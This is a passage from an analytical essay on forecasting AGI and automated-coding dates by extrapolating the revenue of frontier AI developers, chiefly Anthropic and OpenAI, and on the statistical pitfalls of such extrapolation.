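Correcting $70 billion to $50 billion delays the forecast date by a year. About three months of that delay comes from the lower starting level, and the rest comes from the lower growth factor. A longer series is less sensitive to the error. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) gives a run rate of $2 billion at the end of 2023. Growth from that point is 3.6x a year with the wrong figure and 3.2x with the right one, which puts the dates only about seven months apart.

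Epoch AI rates each of its revenue figures "Confident" or "Likely" according to its source, and warns that companies may misstate performance or use different accounting practices. It estimated that OpenAI's revenue grew 3.2x a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, with a 90% interval of 3.0x to 3.4x. It calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the reported figures, which captures the scatter among them. Resampling would not reveal that a company had changed its definition of revenue partway through, so a narrow interval does not rule out an error like the $70 billion.

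The last row of the table rests on weaker evidence than the others. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) names no source for its claims that the run rate stayed flat for two months and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below plan. If the run rate did stay flat, OpenAI's growth stopped after a quarter in which revenue rose by almost half. Until another report confirms the November figure, a forecaster should run the calculation both with and without it.

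### The latest figures

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Booked, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Booked, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Third quarter compared with a year earlier | 12x | Almost 3x |
| Run rate, end of September 2026 | $71 billion | Almost $50 billion |
| Most recent run rate | $81 billion (October 31) | About $50 billion (end of November, unconfirmed) |
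| Sales through cloud platforms | Gross | Net, or partly left out |
| Main source | Stock-market filing | Unnamed people |

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it now has to publish accounts every quarter. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, and forecasters will probably depend on leaks about its revenue until then.

Before fitting a curve, a forecaster should go through the following steps:

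1. Record the period each figure covers, and date a quarterly or yearly total to the middle of that period.
2. Use quarterly revenue where it exists, and the conversion formula only where growth has been steady.
3. Note whether each company reports gross or net, and look for changes in its cloud share and fees.
4. Check a reported run rate by dividing it by 12 and seeing whether the result fits the quarter's booked revenue.
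5. Leave out targets, such as the $100 billion run rate that Reuters' sources expected Anthropic to reach by the end of 2026.
6. Recalculate the date without the least reliable figure, and report both dates if they differ by more than a few months.

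## Extending the revenue of one laboratory

Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than any other candidate series, so extending it gives the earliest dates. In 2026 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, used Anthropic's revenue in a short argument that AGI could arrive within three years.

### Larsen's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anthropic's revenue grew 10x a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
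2. The leading AI company will be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. AGI will therefore arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic would reach $100 billion, and the end of 2028, when it would reach $10 trillion.

Larsen defines AGI as the point at which AI research would slow down more if the AI systems disappeared than if the human researchers did. He trusts the second premise more than almost any other way of anchoring a date, because revenue reflects what AI does in the world. He finds it hard to say which benchmark score or amount of computing power corresponds to AGI. He is less sure of the first premise, because he expects growth to slow at some point, though he can also imagine it continuing until AGI.

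The two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so the forecast spans two years at 10x annual growth. At 5x it runs from mid-2027 to spring 2030, and at 3x from early 2028 to spring 2032. Some readers thought the $100 billion threshold was far too low and suggested at least $1 trillion, which would delay the early date by a year at 10x and by two years at 3x.

Anthropic's accounts support the first premise so far. The company booked $41 million of revenue in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, and booked revenue grew 9.4x in 2024 and 11.9x in 2025. To grow tenfold in 2026, it needs $12.6 billion in the fourth quarter, about a quarter less than it booked in the third. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, so it could reach Larsen's lower threshold around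 the end of the year, as he projected.

Growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 after an exceptional second quarter. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that revenue rose by 145% in the second quarter, a pace of 36x a year. Year-over-year growth fell less than quarterly growth, from almost 15x in the second quarter to 12x in the third. The 15x figure is based on the $787 million that Fortune (2026) reports for the second quarter of 2025.

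An earlier sign of slowing turned out to be misleading. Before Anthropic overtook OpenAI, Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7x a year since July 2025, and cited reports that the company expected 4x or less in 2026. Starting from $9 billion at the end of 2025, growth of 4x a year would have given $29 billion by the end of October 2026, 7x would have given $46 billion, and 10x would have given $61 billion. All three are well below the actual $81 billion.

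Other companies' histories are less encouraging. Epoch AI looked for US companies that grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in revenue in three years during the past half century, and found Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion, which took another ten years. Gilead Sciences more than doubled its revenue in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and Cheniere did the same in 2022 when gas prices jumped, but both companies' revenues then leveled off and fell. A single firm's revenue is more likely than an industry's to depend on one product or one shock.

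### Revenue and computing power

One critic of Larsen's argument expected Anthropic's computing power to roughly triple in 2027 and again in 2028. For revenue to grow tenfold in each of those years, revenue per unit of computing power would have to more than triple each year. In the past Anthropic could raise revenue by shifting computers from research to serving customers, but it can't do that indefinitely.

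Anthropic has recently managed one such tripling. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was 13 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by 329%, or $14.4 billion, according to Financial Express. Those figures imply that spending rose from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, and that revenue per dollar of spending rose from 58 cents to $1.77. If computing became cheaper over that time, Anthropic's computing capacity grew more than its spending did, and its revenue per unit of capacity less than tripled.

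Two more years like this would be much harder. If revenue grew tenfold and computing costs threefold in both 2027 and 2028, each dollar Anthropic spent on computing would have to bring in almost $20 by 2028. Margins that wide would give rivals a strong reason to cut prices. Prices are already falling. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic took 20% off its Claude Opus models in September. Most of the extra revenue would therefore have to come from more efficient models or more valuable work, rather than higher prices for the same output.

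The critic's assumption that computing power will only triple also fits Anthropic's contracts. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's commitments for the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, compared with a pace of $25 billion a year in the first nine months of 2026. The midpoints of the two periods are ten and a half months apart, so spending would be growing at 3.3x a year. Anthropic can add to these contracts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing power, including OpenAI, probably used less than half in total. A laboratory can therefore expand faster than the world's supply of chips for a while by renting capacity that others now use.

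The compute objection makes three consecutive years of 10x growth unlikely, though it does not rule out 10x growth in any particular year. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reached a similar view when they set their median growth factor below 10x.

### The charge of circularity

Another reader called the argument circular because Anthropic can earn $10 trillion a year only if it has AGI, so anyone who predicts that revenue by 2028 has already assumed AGI by 2028. The reader compared this to seeing a puppy double in size within weeks and concluding that it must be a giant mutant, since only a giant mutant could keep growing at that rate.

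If revenue of $10 trillion requires AGI, the probability that Anthropic earns that much by the end of 2028 cannot exceed the probability of AGI by then. Someone who gives AGI by that date a 5% chance must give the revenue 5% or less, and should expect Anthropic's revenue growth to slow.

Larsen answered that puppies are known to stop growing, while AI could in principle do everything people do in the economy. Another reader thought the argument was really about how fast AI is improving, with Anthropic's revenue as the measure. This second defense is better because the growth so far is a fact regardless of what anyone believes about AGI, and it should make a skeptic somewhat less confident that progress is slow.

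How strongly Anthropic's revenue curve bears on AGI depends on where the growth came from. You and Bye distinguish progress, meaning better models, from diffusion, meaning more users, and expect diffusion to slow considerably after a few years. If most of Anthropic's growth came from companies adopting coding tools for the first time, the curve is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems.

The objection applies only to the high threshold. Anthropic is close to $100 billion in revenue with its present models, so one can forecast that it will reach that level without assuming AGI. But for the same reason, reaching $100 billion is weak evidence of AGI.

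One participant suggested that systems only slightly better than today's could bring in $10 trillion after another decade of adoption. A defender of Larsen's argument accepted this and limited the claim to the next few years. If a company reached $10 trillion by 2029, the defender argued, businesses would not have had time to reorganize around a mediocre product, so the AI would have to be good enough to replace professionals directly. On this view, the later the date, the more revenue it takes to indicate AGI, so a single fixed threshold works only for short forecasts.

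### $10 trillion against $800 billion

A commenter compared what Larsen's argument implies for Anthropic with a projection for OpenAI. At the end of 2027, Anthropic would earn $1 trillion and OpenAI $250 billion. A year later, Anthropic would earn $10 trillion and OpenAI $800 billion. Anthropic's share of the two companies' revenue would rise to 80% and then 93%. The commenter expected OpenAI to have plenty of computing power, so OpenAI could make far more money by renting its computers to Anthropic than by running its own models.

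That outcome is possible, but it conflicts with Larsen's reason for the upper threshold. His $10 trillion limit assumes that the leader has only a tenth to a fifth of the market, so the whole industry would earn at least half of world output. If Anthropic reached $10 trillion with 93% of the two companies' revenue, their total would be $10.8 trillion, about 9% of last year's world output of $118 trillion. For the two companies to reach half of world output, Anthropic would have to earn about $55 trillion. Growing from $10 trillion to $55 trillion would take only nine months at 10x annual growth, but a year and a half at 3x.

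OpenAI has also stopped falling behind Anthropic, at least for now, as its revenue grew slightly faster between the second and third quarters of 2026. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter, partly because customers disliked some of its models, and he expects its growth to pick up again in the fourth. The $10 billion rise in Anthropic's run rate during October is consistent with his expectation.

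### From a capability index to a date

The AI Futures Project also extends one developer's revenue, but uses it to estimate how capable AI will be when it automates coding. Its original model relied on the time horizon, which the group had become unhappy with. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough, and forecasters disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upward. In August 2026 the group added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

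The revenue method works in five steps:

1. Take the current score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group used 161, rising by 15 points a year.
2. Fit the leading developer's annualized revenue to the index as an exponential function. If *E* is the index score and *b* the number of points that go with a tenfold rise in revenue, revenue is *R* × 10^((*E* − 161)/*b*), where *R* is revenue today. The record so far gives *b* = 15.
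3. Allow for a slowdown. The group's median growth factors of 5x to 7x correspond to *b* between 21.5 and 17.7, if the index keeps rising by 15 points a year.
4. Guess the revenue *T* at which the leading developer will have just automated coding, and solve for the score: *E* = 161 + *b* × log₁₀(*T*/*R*).
5. Use the full model to estimate when AI reaches that score, given the growth of computing power, the number of human researchers and the speedup from AI itself.

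The next table shows an example with *R* at $65 billion and *T* at $1 trillion. The threshold is illustrative, and the last three columns use constant speeds in place of the full model.

| Revenue growth today | Points per tenfold rise | Score at $1 trillion | Wait at 15 points a year | Wait at 10 points a year | Wait at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 21.5 | 186 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 0.8 years |
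| 7x | 17.7 | 182 | 1.4 years | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 10x | 15 | 179 | 1.2 years | 1.8 years | 0.6 years |

The speed of AI progress matters more here than the choice between 5x and 7x. The guess in step 4 also matters, because if the right threshold is ten times higher, the date is 14 to 17 months later at 15 points a year.

The uplift method requires a similar guess, but its arithmetic is simpler. Kokotajlo assumes that the extra speed, meaning uplift minus one, doubles every five months. For uplift to rise from 2x to 20x, the extra speed must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from 2x in August 2026, uplift would reach 20x in May 2028.

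*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives overall median forecasts for an Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. The agreement between the three methods made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, but it deserves little weight because he guessed the inputs to all three and they all use the same model of how fast AI improves. The group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

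Some evidence also suggests that revenue can grow without a matching gain in coding ability. A post on the blog Second Thoughts used the AI Futures Project's scoring to compare reality with *AI 2027*. Uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point, but the revenue of frontier laboratories had reached 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. If the scoring was right, customers were paying for something other than faster progress toward automated AI research.

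### The November update

On November 10, 2026, less than three months later, the group published forecasts with much earlier dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI.

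None of their six approaches extrapolates revenue. Four extend recent trends in the following: AI's *research taste* (its skill at choosing which experiments to run), how much faster employees think AI makes them, the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, and the speedup that goes with each extra point on the capability index. The fifth is a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The sixth keeps the group's existing model and discards every simulated future that doesn't match new evidence about the current speed of progress. If revenue still has any influence, it is through this last model, which in August used revenue as one of three ways to set the level for automated coding.

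The new evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated in a November 5 report that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3x to 3x, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project translated these estimates into a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November.

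The simple trends now gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the fastest version of the filtered model gave February 2027. All the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz thinks the group went too far and puts the chance of that milestone in 2027 somewhat below half.

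Revenue would not have shown this acceleration. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier, little more than its usual tenfold growth. Revenue should have grown about a hundredfold if AI progressed twice as fast over that year and revenue still grew tenfold for every 15 points on the index. One explanation is that customers can pay only for models they can use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that the acceleration is clear once unreleased internal models are included, but that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. A revenue series therefore lags behind a laboratory's research, and the lag grows if the laboratory holds back its best models.

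Anthropic redacted the most important data behind METR's estimate as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check it the way they can check booked revenue. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, now suspects that more computing power for experiments explains part of the acceleration. He also points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, so its results have no bearing on whether an automated researcher could quickly produce AI that matches experts in every other field, which may depend on collecting data outside the laboratory. The November forecasts, like Larsen's argument, depend heavily on a single company.

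### Market growth and market share

A company's revenue is the size of its market times its share of that market, so its revenue growth factor is the market's growth factor times the factor by which its share changes. A market can keep expanding for a long time, but a company's share of it can never exceed 100%.

Figures from You and Bye can be used to split Anthropic's growth into growth of the market, taken as OpenAI and Anthropic together, and growth of Anthropic's share. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had a run rate of $1 billion out of a combined $6.5 billion, or 15%. By mid-2026 it had $65 billion out of $105 billion, or 62%. Its run rate grew 65-fold because the market grew about 16-fold and its share about 4-fold. On a log scale, the rising share accounts for a third of Anthropic's growth.

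| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Both companies' revenue | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion (9x) | $6.5 billion to $30 billion (4.6x) | 15% to 30% (2x) |
| January to July 2026 | $9 billion to $65 billion (7.2x) | $30 billion to $105 billion (3.5x) | 30% to 62% (2.1x) |
| August to October 2026 | $65 billion to $81 billion (1.2x) | $105 billion to $131 billion (1.2x) | 62% to 62% (1x) |

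Anthropic's share is 62%, so it can grow by at most another factor of 1.6, and only if OpenAI's revenue becomes negligible. The share has not grown since July. Axios (2026) published data in late July that put it at about 60%, and Anthropic's share of quarterly revenue was 63% in both the second and third quarters. Anthropic counts its cloud sales gross, so its share is somewhat lower on a net basis, which leaves slightly more room for growth.

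The limit also depends on which firms are counted in the market. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Including them lowers Anthropic's mid-2026 share to 56% and raises the remaining factor to 1.8. The factor is 2.7 against the $175 billion estimate for the whole generative AI industry, although part of that sum goes to firms that build products on Anthropic's models.

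Much of the growth behind Anthropic's rising share came from existing customers spending more rather than from customers switching from OpenAI, whose revenue also tripled in a year. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. The ceiling applies either way, because once Anthropic has most of the market, heavier use by its customers is market growth, and its revenue can't outpace the total for long.

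For Larsen's late date to hold, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 9.2x a year, from $81 billion at the end of October 2026 to $10 trillion by the end of 2028. Even if Anthropic took over OpenAI's entire business, the two companies' combined revenue would have to grow 7.4x a year. Their combined revenue grew about threefold in 2024 and between four- and fivefold in 2025. It grew at a pace of 7.5x a year in the first part of 2026, by You and Bye's estimate, but that pace would have to last for more than two years.

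### Picking the fastest grower

Larsen chose Anthropic after it had grown 10x a year for three years. If another laboratory had grown that fast, a similar argument would probably have used it instead. Choosing the fastest-growing company in hindsight makes the growth factor too high on average, because the fastest growth usually comes from both a growing market and the company's own temporary advantages.

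Suppose five laboratories sell AI, and each has an even chance every year of growing its revenue 8x or 2x, depending on whose new model customers like best. The geometric mean of these growth rates is 4x a year. After one year, there is a 97% chance that at least one laboratory has grown 8x. A forecaster who extrapolates that laboratory's growth expects its revenue to rise a hundredfold in 2.2 years. But the laboratory is no more likely than the others to grow 8x again, and at 4x a year the same rise takes 3.3 years.

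You and Bye report that OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. By the end of 2023, its run rate was about $2 billion and had grown well over 10x in a year, so its revenue was the obvious series to extrapolate. Applying Larsen's argument to OpenAI with 10x annual growth would have put AGI between September 2025, when revenue would have reached $100 billion, and September 2027. But OpenAI's growth slowed to about 3x in 2024, and its run rate in August 2025 was $13 billion, according to Epoch AI. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have given Anthropic a similar one-time boost since late 2025, though later abilities, such as completing large projects alone, could bring more boosts.

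Three years of fast growth are less likely to be luck than one, so Anthropic probably has lasting strengths, but its lead is fragile. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. Customers can also switch to free models that trail the best paid ones by about four months. On the developer platform Vercel, such models handled more than half of all text in August 2026, up from 13% in April, although Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money spent there.

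A forecaster can avoid picking one company by using the revenue of whichever developer earns the most at each date. This series follows OpenAI until early 2026 and Anthropic afterward. It grew 4.3x a year, from $5.5 billion at the beginning of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026, while Anthropic's revenue grew 11x a year over the same period.

The switching series also fits Larsen's second premise better, because that premise is about the leading company, and OpenAI was the leader at the end of 2025. If the leader's revenue grows 4.3x a year, it passes $100 billion at the end of 2026, as in Larsen's forecast, but doesn't reach $10 trillion until early 2030.

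The AI Futures Project's method has a similar mismatch. It is meant to use the leading developer's revenue, but its tenfold rise for every 15 points on the index matches Anthropic's past growth. The index rises 15 points a year. The highest revenue of any developer grew 4.8x a year up to July 2026, or tenfold for every 22 points. The group's choice of 5x to 7x corrects for most of this mismatch, although the group gives an expected slowdown as its reason.

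The drawback of switching between companies is that the series grew more slowly than the two companies' combined revenue, which rose 5.2x a year, because the leader's share fell from 85% when OpenAI was far ahead to 62% under Anthropic. That decline can't continue for long. With two developers, the leader always has at least half of the total, so combined revenue can never be more than twice the leader's, a gap equal to less than six months of growth at 4.3x a year.

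## Extending the sum of the frontier developers

When one frontier developer wins business from another, their combined revenue does not change. If a bank moves a $10 million contract from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue rises by $10 million and OpenAI's falls by the same amount. The total grows when customers spend more on AI, or when these developers take business from companies outside the group.

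A total also grows more steadily than its parts. Suppose the five laboratories from the earlier example start with equal revenue, and each has an even chance of growing 8x or 2x in a year. Their total grows 4.4x or 5.6x in 20 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, and 8x in only one.

The cancellation is imperfect because Anthropic reports its cloud sales gross and OpenAI does not. If the bank had bought OpenAI's models through a cloud company, OpenAI would have recorded perhaps $8 million of the $10 million, or nothing. The bank's move to Anthropic would then raise the total by at least $2 million, even though the bank spends no more.

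### OpenAI and Anthropic combined

You and Bye add the two companies' run rates because part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with a larger rival. The last column of the table shows when revenue would equal last year's world output of $118 trillion if each period's growth continued from $105 billion in August 2026.

| Period | Combined run rate | Annual growth | Equals world output |
|---|---|---|---|
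| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1x | Late 2032 |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7x | Early 2031 |
| January to August 2026 | $30 billion to $105 billion | 7.5x | Early 2030 |
| Whole period | $2.1 billion to $105 billion | 4.5x | Spring 2031 |

Extending different stretches of the same series gives dates almost three years apart. If revenue triples every year, as in You and Bye's naive calculation, it takes 6.4 years to grow from $105 billion to the size of today's world economy, reaching it at the beginning of 2033. If the world economy also grows 5% a year in nominal terms, revenue takes three or four months longer to match it.

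You and Bye conclude from the calculation that either growth will slow within six years or AI will have reshaped the whole economy. On the same path, the leading developers would match the revenue of the largest technology companies in one to two years. In less than four years, their annual revenue would equal the amount by which the world economy now grows each year. Forecasters can therefore check before 2033 whether revenue is still on this path.

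You and Bye offer two interpretations of the acceleration of 2026. One is that it may be a one-time boost from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. Growth would then slow once most of the likely customers have these agents, as OpenAI's growth did after the launch of ChatGPT. Epoch AI compared a constant growth rate for OpenAI with one that changes once, and the data better supported a change, from 13.8x a year to 3.2x at the end of 2023.

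Alternatively, each new level of ability may bring its own wave of adoption. For example, agents that can do office work outside programming would start a new wave before the one from coding ends. You and Bye do not choose between these interpretations, because nobody knows how many such levels lie ahead.

Growth has slowed since the spring. According to You and Bye, combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then doubled again in around four months, still a pace of 8x a year. They warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take this literally. By the end of October, the total had grown from $105 billion to $131 billion. That is a pace of 2.4x a year if the $105 billion dates from the end of July, as Anthropic's figure does, and 2.9x if it dates from mid-August, as OpenAI's does.

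Booked revenue looks stronger. The two companies together booked $18.3 billion in the second quarter and $27.0 billion in the third, a rise of 48%. Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply revenue by just under 4.8, about the same as in 2025. But this comparison measures growth from mid-May to mid-August, so it misses any change in the autumn.

The claim that OpenAI stopped growing in the autumn has a better source than the EconoTimes article. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) gives the same $50 billion for the end of November, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources. EconoTimes probably took its figure from there, so the two articles are not independent. The Journal's sources mostly blame the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, growth paused because of a product failure, not because customers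 have all the AI they want.

Anthropic's growth also slowed because in August it cut off customers who had broken its rules, which will not happen every quarter. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports the company's estimate that these customers supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September. Growth among the customers it kept was probably a few percentage points higher than the reported 47%.

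The 7.5x pace has therefore ended for now, but the evidence doesn't yet show whether growth is returning to its 2025 rate or will keep declining. Until it does, 7.5x is a poor choice for the growth factor. Factors from 3x to 4.7x give dates between early 2031 and the beginning of 2033.

### The December 2025 extrapolation

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 calculation also extrapolates the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies in Epoch AI's database. It reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

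The group's starting figure of $20 billion seems to have been a few months old. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's run rate in August 2025 was $13 billion and Anthropic's was $5 billion, for a total of $18 billion. At the group's growth factor of 4.1x, that total grows to $32 billion by the end of December, close to the $30 billion in the combined series. Starting from $30 billion at the end of 2025 makes the group's date only three months earlier, September 2031. Starting from $131 billion at the end of October 2026 gives July 2031.

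The growth factor matters more than the starting figure here too. Combined revenue grew 4.4-fold in the first ten months of 2026, or 5.9x a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion in August 2030.

The 4.4-fold rise also passes Kokotajlo's test of 4x growth in 2026. But if we subtract the fees Anthropic pays to cloud platforms from its revenue, using the rates estimated earlier for 2025 and the first half of 2026, the total has grown almost exactly 4x.

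The group cautioned in its post that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. It also mentioned a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. The combined series was a little over two and a half years old in August 2026, so the rule supports extending it to the spring of 2029. If revenue grew 4.1x a year until then, it would reach about $4 trillion. Reaching $100 trillion would take another two and a quarter years at that rate, and past growth is much weaker evidence for that period.

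### Why a total can speed up when no member does

The growth factor of a total is the average of its members' growth factors, weighted by their shares of revenue. If company *i* has share *s*ᵢ and growth factor *g*ᵢ, the total's growth factor is

*G* = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

A company that grows faster than the total makes up a larger share of it each year, so its growth factor gets more weight in the average. The table shows this for a company with $20 billion in revenue growing 3x a year and another with $9 billion growing 10x, roughly the positions of OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of 2026.

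| | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Faster company's share | Total's growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | 31% | 5.2x |
| After one year | $60 billion | $90 billion | $150 billion | 60% | 7.2x |
| After two years | $180 billion | $900 billion | $1,080 billion | 83% | 8.8x |

The total's growth factor rises toward 10x as the faster company's share of revenue grows, even though neither company speeds up. If the members' growth factors stay constant, the yearly increase in *G* equals their share-weighted variance divided by *G*. In the first year the variance is 10.5, so *G* rises by 10.5 / 5.2, or 2.0. The effect disappears if all members grow at the same rate, and it is small if one of them has nearly all the revenue.

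Some of the acceleration in the combined series comes from this effect. The next table compares the total's actual growth with what it would have been if each company had kept its growth factor from the year before. The table uses rounded run rates, so its 2025 growth is 4.6x rather than You and Bye's 4.7x.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Total, if both had kept their previous growth | Total, actual |
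|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.8x | 10x | | 3.1x |
| 2025 | 3.8x | 9x | 3.9x | 4.6x |
| January to August 2026, at an annual pace | 2.8x | 30x | 5.2x | 7.5x |

About half of the acceleration in 2025 came from Anthropic's larger weight in the total, and the other half from faster growth at OpenAI. In 2026 the larger weight explains only about a fifth, and faster growth at Anthropic explains the rest, since OpenAI slowed down. A forecaster who extends the total at 7.5x therefore relies on one company's exceptional half-year, which adding the companies together was supposed to avoid.

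### Extending the total or its members

A forecaster can fit one growth factor to the total, or extend each company separately and add up the results. The two methods give different dates even when they start from the same figures.

Suppose the two companies in the example had also grown 3x and 10x in the year before. Their total would have risen from $7.6 billion to $29 billion, or 3.8x, and a forecaster who looks only at the total would extend it at that rate.

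| Threshold | Total extended at 3.8x | Each company extended separately | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2.6 years | 2.0 years | 0.7 years |
| $10 trillion | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.3 years |
| $100 trillion | 6.1 years | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |

Extending each company's revenue separately and adding the results gives almost the same forecast as extending the fastest grower's revenue alone. The faster company alone reaches $100 trillion in just over four years, and including the slower one brings the date forward by three days. All the objections to extending Anthropic's revenue therefore apply here too.

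Extending each company's revenue separately also assumes that one can grow 10x a year without holding back the other. This is reasonable if they serve different customers, for example if one mostly sells chatbot subscriptions to consumers and the other sells coding tools to businesses. A single growth factor for the total would then be too low, because it ignores the faster-growing market's rising share of the total. If the companies compete for the same customers, part of the faster one's growth comes from taking the other's customers and has to end, so extending them separately gives dates that are too early.

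OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly compete. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's third-quarter recovery partly to aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on AI agents, where Anthropic had pulled ahead. According to Grandhi, many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their use as rival models improve. When the companies compete like this, their combined revenue is the better basis for a forecast, and extending each company's revenue separately is useful mainly for setting an early limit on the date.

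Even the total has grown partly because the developers' share of the world's AI computing power has risen, which cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world has. Once they use most of the world's AI computing power, they can expand only as fast as chip makers and data-center builders do. If they used 30% of it now, and their computing power tripled each year while the world's doubled, they would have all of it after three years. After that, their revenue could keep tripling only if they earned 50% more per unit of computing power each year.

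### Which developers to include

Forecasters usually add up the revenue of whichever companies have published or leaked figures. Epoch AI's database concentrates on revenue from "pure-play" companies, which do little besides AI, and had not covered Alibaba because there was too little data. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) explains that the database is for companies whose core business includes training their own models. It leaves out cloud companies, chip makers, sellers of training data and firms that build products on other companies' models. Beyond that it has no formal criteria. In September 2025 it held 30 revenue records for seven companies.

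Anyone who downloads the data should check the type of each record, because the column of revenue "normalized to annual" contains both run rates and revenue booked over whole calendar years. Fitting a curve to the entire column would mix the two.

#### Google

Google is the largest omission. Its Gemini AI models are among the most capable, but it doesn't publish what it earns from them. Its other disclosures allow a rough estimate.

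Google's chief executive said in his prepared remarks, *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), that customers who connect their own software to Google's models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute in mid-2026. That is almost 12 quadrillion tokens a year. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers charge by the million. If Google earns an average of between 25 cents and $1 per million tokens, which is an assumption, these customers pay it about $3 billion to $12 billion a year.

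Consumers' payments for Gemini are part of a revenue line that also includes YouTube subscriptions and devices. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports that this line brought in $14.3 billion for the quarter, up 11%. The increase amounts to less than $6 billion a year. AI subscriptions cannot have added more than that unless sales of something else in the line fell, and YouTube accounts for part of the increase.

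Google also sells AI subscriptions to businesses but doesn't disclose the revenue from them. Total Gemini revenue of $15 billion a year in the summer of 2026 is plausible, and $30 billion would be high. At 3x annual growth, adding $15 billion to OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $105 billion makes a forecast date six or seven weeks earlier, and adding $30 billion makes it less than three months earlier.

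The effect on the growth factor is also small. Pichai said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that revenue from Google Cloud products built on the company's generative AI models rose by nearly 800%, or almost ninefold, in the year to the first quarter of 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 5.8x over the same period, assuming their revenue rose steadily during 2025. If all of Google's AI revenue had grown ninefold, to $10 billion, including it would have raised the total's growth factor to 6.1x. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take one month less.

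By the summer, leaving out Google may instead have overstated growth. Google's token volume rose by 60% in the first quarter but only 38% in the second, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was growing by about two thirds a quarter. Tokens are an imperfect guide to revenue because their price changes.

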